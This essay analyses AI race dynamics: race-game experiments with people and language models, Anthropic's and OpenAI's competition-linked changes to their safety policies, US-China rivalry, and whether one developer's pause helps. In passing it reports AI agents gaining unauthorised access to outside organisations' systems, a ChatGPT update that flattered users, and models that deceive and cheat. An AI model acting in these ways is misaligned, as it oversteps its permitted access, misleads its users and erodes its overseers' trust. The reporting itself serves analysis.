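After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

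The size of this effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds by only about a third, and the result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the stronger association may therefore come from pairs that were more reckless throughout, rather than from players responding to the latest move.

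The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and too weak to justify the word "drives" in the study's title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player in a level race. This difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the regression includes the player's first-round choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it doesn't. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relation disappears or reverses slightly. A simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position across all situations doesn't support the idea that being behind makes people reckless.

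Exploratory results like these are a good reason to run another experiment, but they cannot confirm the ideas they suggested. Researchers who try several regressions on the same data will sometimes find a statistically significant pattern by chance. The response to rivals is better supported than the effect of falling behind, because it appears in every version of the main regression that includes the rival's last move. It also fits earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often copy the other player's last move. But a rival's move is partly a reaction to what the player did before, so the association may not be causal. An experiment in which a computer chose the rival's moves at random would be a much better test.

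A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much Unsafe play competition caused. Unsafe paid more in every round, and some people might have chosen it without anyone to beat. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments with contests, which come closer to showing the effect of competition. People often take more risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, although the results vary with the rules and with past wins and losses. Those contests were about money rather than safety, and in them, as in the AI race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Neither kind of experiment therefore shows how willing competitors are to endanger other people.

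The results also fit the theory poorly. Fernández Domingos and Han built a small evolutionary model with the three strategies from *To regulate or not* and a fourth, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. When its players strongly tend to imitate success, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99 percent, 98 percent and 2 percent at the three levels of risk, but the participants' behaviour barely changed between the last two levels. The model came closer to the data only when its players imitated success loosely and sometimes switched strategy at random. People seem to respond to a race much less sharply than the evolutionary models assume.

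### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who again included Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

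GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average of 56 percent, but it did not play like a human. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do. The people also varied much more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, human play appeared in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two.

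A language model's choices here may also reflect the wording of the prompt more than the competition. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, the gamble they chose beforehand made almost no difference.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues questioned one model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison did not include Qwen. Those seven may have understood the game better, but they were not given the same test, so their choices are weak evidence of a strategy.

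Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. In most of the formal models, danger rises as competitors join. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't support the idea that the two language models become steadily more reckless as competitors join, but they don't refute the theory either, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

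### When players advise a government

In another kind of exercise, players argue about a crisis instead of choosing between two buttons. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario designed by RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, participants advised the US president after intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached it and asked for government support.

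Participants gave opposite advice in response to the same news. Those who thought arriving first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

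This fits the worked example with two developers and suggests that a rival's progress does not automatically make people careless. The evidence is only suggestive, because the discussions that Predd and colleagues summarise cannot show whether participants' beliefs led them to their advice or whether they chose beliefs to suit it. Every run also began with a Chinese crash programme, so there is no calmer run to compare them with.

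### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest case of a company citing its rivals when it weakened a safety commitment is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The new policy relies instead on a roadmap of planned safety work, reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and outside review.

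Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. It argued in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and a remark by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported a statement in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The two are closely related, because a rule that applied to all developers would have removed much of the disadvantage of pausing.

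Competition was not the only reason given for the change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board welcomed it because the company would no longer be tying itself to the mast. That is an argument against fixed triggers in general, and a company with no rivals could make it too. thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic may already have been deciding case by case whether its arguments for a release were good enough, in which case the new text mostly brought the policy into line with what the company was already doing.

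People outside Anthropic had taken the old pledge seriously, and the company had let them rely on it, whether or not it would ever have paused. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they told him to hold Anthropic to it.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask whether Anthropic would still pause if doing so did not help a rival. Version 3.0 contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A company that wanted only more flexibility would not have needed to mention its rivals' progress, so this is evidence that competition was a real motive. But the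 leading companies are often only a few months apart, so a promise with this condition restricts Anthropic very little. A pause would also hurt Anthropic's revenue even if it had no rivals, and we cannot tell from the policy how much that mattered. Even after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training later in 2026.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with severe risks, also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

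The clause resembles the pattern in the experiment, where players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did. One argument for the clause, which does not depend on market share, is that withholding dangerous help prevents less harm once anyone can get the same help from a rival's model. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second system that escaped human control would add to the danger even if one had already escaped.

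If every developer strictly followed this clause, none could be the first to reduce its safeguards, and the clause would never take effect. It matters when one developer has no such rule or when companies disagree about which safeguards are comparable. A careless developer could then lead the others to reduce their safeguards to a level only slightly above its own. The clause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to affect its standards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered them for this reason.

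### Shorter tests and later reports

The best-known report of shortened testing also concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine its new model o3 before the planned release. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

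Both explanations may be true. Developers can use automated tests to answer familiar questions quickly, and those with experience of earlier models don't need to start again each time. But some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that certain dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Automation cannot replace that kind of search unless the developer already knows what to look for. The comparison is still a poor measure of competition's effect, because GPT-4 was a much less familiar kind of system when OpenAI tested it.

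Late safety reports are harder to blame on competition. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on its testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Competition may well explain why Google wanted users to have the model early, but it is a weaker explanation for the late model card, since writing up tests Google had already run should not have delayed the launch for long. The same delay would have occurred if Google had given the card low priority or defined "experimental" broadly.

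### When rivalry rewards care

Rivals also compete for people, and some of the people they most want care about safety. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Without a rival to hire him, he would have had to give up frontier work to leave, and OpenAI would have had less reason to worry about losing him. His move shows how a careless company can lose valued staff to a competitor. One prominent departure does not show that researchers in general choose employers this way, and high pay or a promising project can attract them to a less careful company.

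Customers can have a similar effect when they notice the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days, after many users complained. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had sensed something was wrong before the launch, but users who tried the new version in brief trials had seemed to like it.

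Competition for customers works best against faults that customers can see and that affect them directly. A business has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its data or deletes its files. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, because most of the victims would not be customers. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable while doing little to reduce the largest risks.

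## Are the United States and China in a race worth winning?

American politicians and executives often say that the United States cannot slow down because China won't. This argument combines three claims: that the two states compete in AI, that both are racing to build superhuman AI, and that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. The competition is easy to document. There is much less evidence that either government is racing towards superhuman AI, and the claim about a lasting advantage is a forecast that nobody can test yet.

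### What the two governments plan

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race", and the plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance". Both governments want to lead, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that they want to lead in different things. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, is mainly about spreading AI through industry to support growth. It doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) or superintelligence, which would far exceed people. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing also hasn't centralized the country's computing power, which a state-led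 AGI project would probably require.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Low spending is only weak evidence of low ambition, since Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips.

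The American government is not clearly racing towards AGI either. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for it in 2024, but Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, which is a contest for market share with no definite end. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 survey, quotes a critique according to which the only real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

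*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". The qualification is needed because published plans cannot rule out a secret programme.

### How far behind China is

Some estimates of the gap compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. But in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28 percent, according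 to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

New American models and a change in the index's method explain some of that difference, but percentages also depend heavily on the choice of tests. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop, a task easy enough that most of the sites worked perfectly and the models differed mainly in price. The cost ranged from $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max to $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

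China's best AI models are about half a year behind America's. 80,000 Hours reports that they score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, but this compares open-weight models with the frontier, regardless of country. Finally, it cites a projection that China might fall nine months behind if American companies prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

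China's lag also depends on how much it can learn from the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if they could not follow American work closely. They benefit from distillation, published ideas, and methods that American companies have already shown to work. The estimate relies on a guess about what China would have achieved alone, so it is less certain than a comparison of test scores. But if it is even roughly right, a slowdown by American developers would probably slow China too, because China would have less to copy.

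### Chip controls as a race policy

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, some of the officials and advisers behind its policy feared that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the rest. Anyone who believes this has good reason to slow China's AI development, even at a high cost to American chipmakers.

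The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race but relaxed some of the export controls on chips. In 2025 it allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts that decision with the title of the administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every reason to make its own. That argument makes sense if the two countries are competing for market share, but it would be strange if the race decided the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues therefore count the sales as evidence that Washington has not consistently been racing.

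More recently, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases as a result and that DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. Controls can thus slow Chinese developers now while giving them a reason to stop relying on American suppliers. Chris McGuire argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the two countries already have separate systems of chip production and that total computing power matters most. On that measure, the United States is much further ahead than the lag of about six months suggests.

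### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) divides the case for racing, which it opposes, into four premises: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and at least one rival is racing or is likely to start.

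The argument for racing is strongest if recursive self-improvement lets a lead of six months grow until the follower has no way to resist. The follower could not rely on the leader's promises, because nobody could enforce them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, saying that a country can take time to make AI safe only if it has a healthy lead over its rival.

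Even a government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could decide to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, gives an example. Suppose the US government believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. If the US government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

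The case is vulnerable because it treats the 20 percent as fixed. If American restraint or an agreement could bring that figure below 10 percent, holding back would be the safer choice. Washington might also hold back even at 20 percent if it cared more about human extinction than about Chinese domination.

Evidence that China is not racing today weakens this case but does not defeat it, because China might start later. The evidence also makes the matter less urgent, since the United States would have some time to notice the change and respond.

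### Three arguments against racing

The three main arguments against racing all depend on how a state ranks four outcomes. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| Outcome | Case for racing, as its critics describe it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
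| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

Each column has its own scale, so only the order within it matters. The last column applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to two equally capable states, assuming that the loser gets nothing and that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.

In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, but argue that these premises make racing dangerous even for the winner. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader finishes the project. If the rival can steal the technology instead, it has less reason to attack, but the leader loses its advantage. Progress fast enough to produce a decisive advantage would also leave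 little time to learn how to control the system, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democracy.

With these payoffs, the two states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. A state should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is given a generous payoff of 10. If the payoff were 3, the threshold would be 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman say that their argument needs only a mild preference for mutual restraint. A mild preference is enough to make this an assurance game, but it makes trust much harder to establish.

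The most doubtful step is the claim that racing while the other country holds back is worse than mutual restraint. An optimist may think that a country far ahead of its rivals could control superintelligence and remain a democracy. The threat of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing too, find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although they think this might change if AI capabilities were visibly running away.

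**Against racing to AGI.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma in the second column and change two payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises several independent risks, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. Technical work on controlling AI cannot remove all of these risks, and laws and treaties take time. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may require a large lead. A country slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

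These changes don't get a cautious state to hold back. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back does better to race. The payoff for racing alone may be too high, since many of the risks described would also threaten a state that did so. If it were 2.5, restraint would be the better response to a rival that holds back.

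The argument also depends on the claim that a state can make its rival much less likely to race by holding back, and can use agreements, sanctions or deterrence if that is not enough. This is plausible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not measure how large the effect would be. They also take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

In "Are we Doomed to an AI Race?", Roussel and colleagues model how bad a loss of control must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. A state that races is faster but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions and still has an 18 percent chance of winning against an equally capable racer in the version used for the table.

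In that version, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, so a government that considers human extinction a hundred times as bad as victory is good should pause alone.

The thresholds also depend on who is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader would then pause, even if the other state raced, once losing control was 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower would not join a pause until losing control was 3.6 times as bad, because cutting corners is its main chance of winning. A larger American lead would therefore make it easier for Washington to pause but harder to persuade Beijing to join. This is a problem for Amodei's advice to keep the democracies' lead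 "as large as possible", which Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The paper's weakest part is its evidence that governments are coming to see a loss of control as bad enough to justify a pause. Much of it consists of open letters, Western opinion polls and steps by earlier governments, such as Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The model's "pause" is also milder than a ban on superintelligence, because a state that pauses can still win. Under a ban, neither state could win the prize, so both would need another reason to accept it.

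The agreement among these critics is not independent confirmation, because Dung is also an author of the papers by Roussel and colleagues and by Rendall and colleagues. Two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The critics' arguments show that a race can be irrational even for its likely winner. Whether the race between the United States and China is irrational depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be if one state reached it alone, and the two camps disagree about that.

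### Does talk of a race help create one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. In an assurance game, a government that announces that it intends to win gives its rival less reason to expect restraint. The rival then speeds up, which seems to justify the first government's decision to race.

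American companies have used talk of a race with China to influence policy. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. Politicians of both parties have adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China".

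It is harder to show that this talk has changed China's behaviour. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes the effect that critics fear. China also responds to American actions, and being cut off from advanced chips probably matters more to Beijing than slogans do.

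The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a famous precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians claimed that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few of these missiles and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration still continued a large build-up, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force later in the decade, though the scare was not the only cause of either build-up.

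Americans can see that they are ahead in AI because anyone can test the released models. Qian argues that this has not reassured them. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe, nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks that anxiety about China leads them to exaggerate its other strengths. Better measurements of the gap may therefore do little to end the race. Test scores also can't show what Beijing would do with superhuman AI if it could build it, which is the more important uncertainty.

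### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow down

According to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an essay by Amodei in September 2026 led the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI to support slower development within a day. Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Rendall and colleagues quote these words from a New York Times report of 14 September. According to the report's headline, Trump also thinks a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. He assumed that winning would be an advantage and gave China no reason to expect American restraint.

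This was consistent with his administration's earlier position. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists earlier in 2026 to call for international cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

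Beijing's response was more ambiguous. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the* (2026) reported on 15 September that both countries were expressing concern about the technology's risks. But a month later, El Financiero reported that neither government seemed willing to slow down.

Washington has designed its later measures to slow only China. Besides the tighter rules on renting computing power, the administration may ban Chinese models from the American market, though that would probably be unpopular with companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which use them. If these measures widen the American lead, they will remove one common objection to slowing AI development at home. They will also give Beijing more reason to see a proposal for mutual restraint as an attempt to keep it in second place.

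## Is it futile for one actor to hold back?

Trump's answer to the calls for restraint and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause share the idea that if one side holds back, the other will go ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to companies in *Who Can Say No?*, arguing that a company that stops alone may give up its position and much of its earlier work without making anyone safer. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei ruled out doing much to slow down because others would go ahead regardless, according to thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

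The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals would reach the same capability almost as soon.
2. They would be less careful with it.
3. The restraint of one developer would not change what they do.
4. The developer that held back would lose its influence.

If rivals would reach the same capabilities almost as soon and would not change course, one developer's pause gains little time. That makes the pause pointless, but it does harm only if it puts a less careful developer in front or deprives the pausing developer of influence it would have used well.

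### How much time one pause gains

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for *d* months, while everyone else carries on as before. The world reaches the next level of capability when either of them does, so the pause delays that date by the smaller of *d* and *L*. If the lead is three months, a six-week pause delays it by six weeks and a six-month pause delays it by three months. A follower's pause causes no direct delay, because the leader still arrives on the same date.

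A pause shorter than the lead also lets the rival get closer without arriving first, so the worry about less careful rivals does not apply. The leader can therefore use its lead to work on safety. Once the lead is gone, further waiting doesn't delay the technology's arrival, and it leaves the rival ahead for longer.

The leading developer has to guess how long its lead is. If the lead is equally likely to be one month or five, a three-month pause delays the frontier by two months on average, and the developer has a 50% chance of losing first place.

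In a February 2025 interview summarised in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei said he wanted export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China, and proposed using part of that time for safeguards. Amodei (2026) argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But by November he put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, and the leads among American companies at a few months. On those figures, no American company could take an extra year alone without losing its lead, and the American industry as a whole might not be able to either.

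The value of slowing down also depends on what a developer does with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model shows that a lone pause may gain little directly. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the first stage would be delayed by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were also level in late November. If their private models were level too,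 *L* was close to zero, and the delay did almost nothing directly to hold back the frontier. Its value would then lie in a safer model at Anthropic and in whatever effect it had on rivals.

### When rivals respond

The calculation changes if rivals respond to the pause. With a three-month lead, the frontier arrives later by these amounts:

| What the nearest rival does | Six-week pause | Six-month pause |
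|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Arrives two months sooner than it would have | 1 month | 1 month |
| Arrives one month later than it would have | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Pauses for as long as the leader | 6 weeks | 6 months |

If the rival arrived four months sooner than it would have, the frontier would come a month earlier than if nobody had paused, and restraint would be worse than futile. A model by Roussel and colleagues gives this worry some theoretical support. In one region of the model, the leader pauses while the laggard "sprints for the window", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes it. But anyone who thinks that rivals are already going as fast as they can should not expect them to go much faster unless they gain something from the pause, for example by hiring the leader's staff or winning its customers.

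A pause by the leader may slow rivals that depend on its work, as Chinese developers depend on American research and models. The pause delays the frontier most if rivals copy it, though they don't have to copy all of it. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six, the frontier is delayed by the full six months as long as the nearest rival pauses for three and every other developer within six months of the leader also slows down enough. If one of those developers is four months behind and ignores the pause, the delay is only four months.

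The leader will not know in advance how its rivals will respond. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that all its close rivals copy a six-month pause, a 20 percent chance that the nearest one arrives two months sooner, and a 60 percent chance that nothing changes. The average delay is then 3.2 months, almost the same as the 3 months if nobody responded. The possibility that rivals will speed up therefore makes a pause futile only if they are considerably more likely to speed up than to follow.

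### One restrained developer in Gan's model

Gan calculates what happens when one of three equally placed developers limits the share of its computing power it uses for capability research. With all three racing at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share if only one developer adopts the limit | Catastrophe, one developer restrained | Catastrophe, all three restrained |
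|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one developer acting alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three, a little less than its one-third share of the industry. Gan correctly concludes that lone restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but a fall from 75 to 57 percent is still considerable.

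Little of this benefit comes from the rivals' response. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that rivals that put 35 percent of their computing power into research would finish the takeoff period in about 20 months instead of 18. If the rivals did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would still fall to about 61 percent, so 14 of the 18 points come from the restrained developer's own work becoming safer. This depends on the assumption that each developer creates a third of the danger. If nearly all the danger came from whichever developer was in front, most of those 14 points would disappear.

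The rivals slow down in this example because their prospects improve. When one developer drops back almost completely, each of the other two has about a one in two chance of winning the commercial prize, up from one in three. A month's head start now adds 1.9 percentage points to that chance instead of 1.7, which is a reason to hurry. But each rival's expected payoff has also grown by about a quarter, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. This second effect is slightly larger, so a rival now accepts another month of delay if that lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.075, compared with 0.083 before (the racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month).

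With a smaller prize, rivals may speed up instead. Gan shows that when one of *N* equal developers makes a small cut, the others slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is less. For three developers, the threshold is three times that value. Gan assumes exactly this ratio in the example, so the two rivals don't respond to a small cut, while a large one slows them somewhat. For two developers, the threshold is zero, so the other always slows down. For four, it is eight times the value, so at the ratio Gan assumes, the three rivals would speed up if they had spare computing power.

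All this assumes that each developer sets its research share once and keeps to it. Rivals that watch each other can do better, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where a leader slows down because it expects the follower to stop at the safety threshold too. Gan's figures may therefore understate how much one developer's restraint helps in an industry where companies quickly notice and respond to each other's decisions.

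### Would rivals be less careful?

In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests for whether models give out dangerous biological information, because it blocked none of the requests. This is some evidence that developers differ in how careful they are, but it comes from a competitor and is almost two years old.

The futility argument, however, depends on which developer would take the lead, and that would not necessarily be the least careful one. If Anthropic fell behind, the new leader would probably be OpenAI or Google, not DeepSeek. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'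 systems. Amodei describes the incidents elsewhere in the industry as less severe. He may be right, but they hardly show that the danger depends mainly on which of these companies is ahead.

Every developer can also believe that its rivals are less careful, and they cannot all be right. This is one reason Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people in the field should not rely only on forecasts of consequences. He points out that there were plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project, and for dropping the bombs on Japan, as lesser horrors that would prevent greater ones. He recommends principles that limit the damage if the person following them has misjudged the situation. Racing in the belief that everyone else is worse does badly by that standard, because it is most dangerous when that belief is wrong.

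### The race to the top

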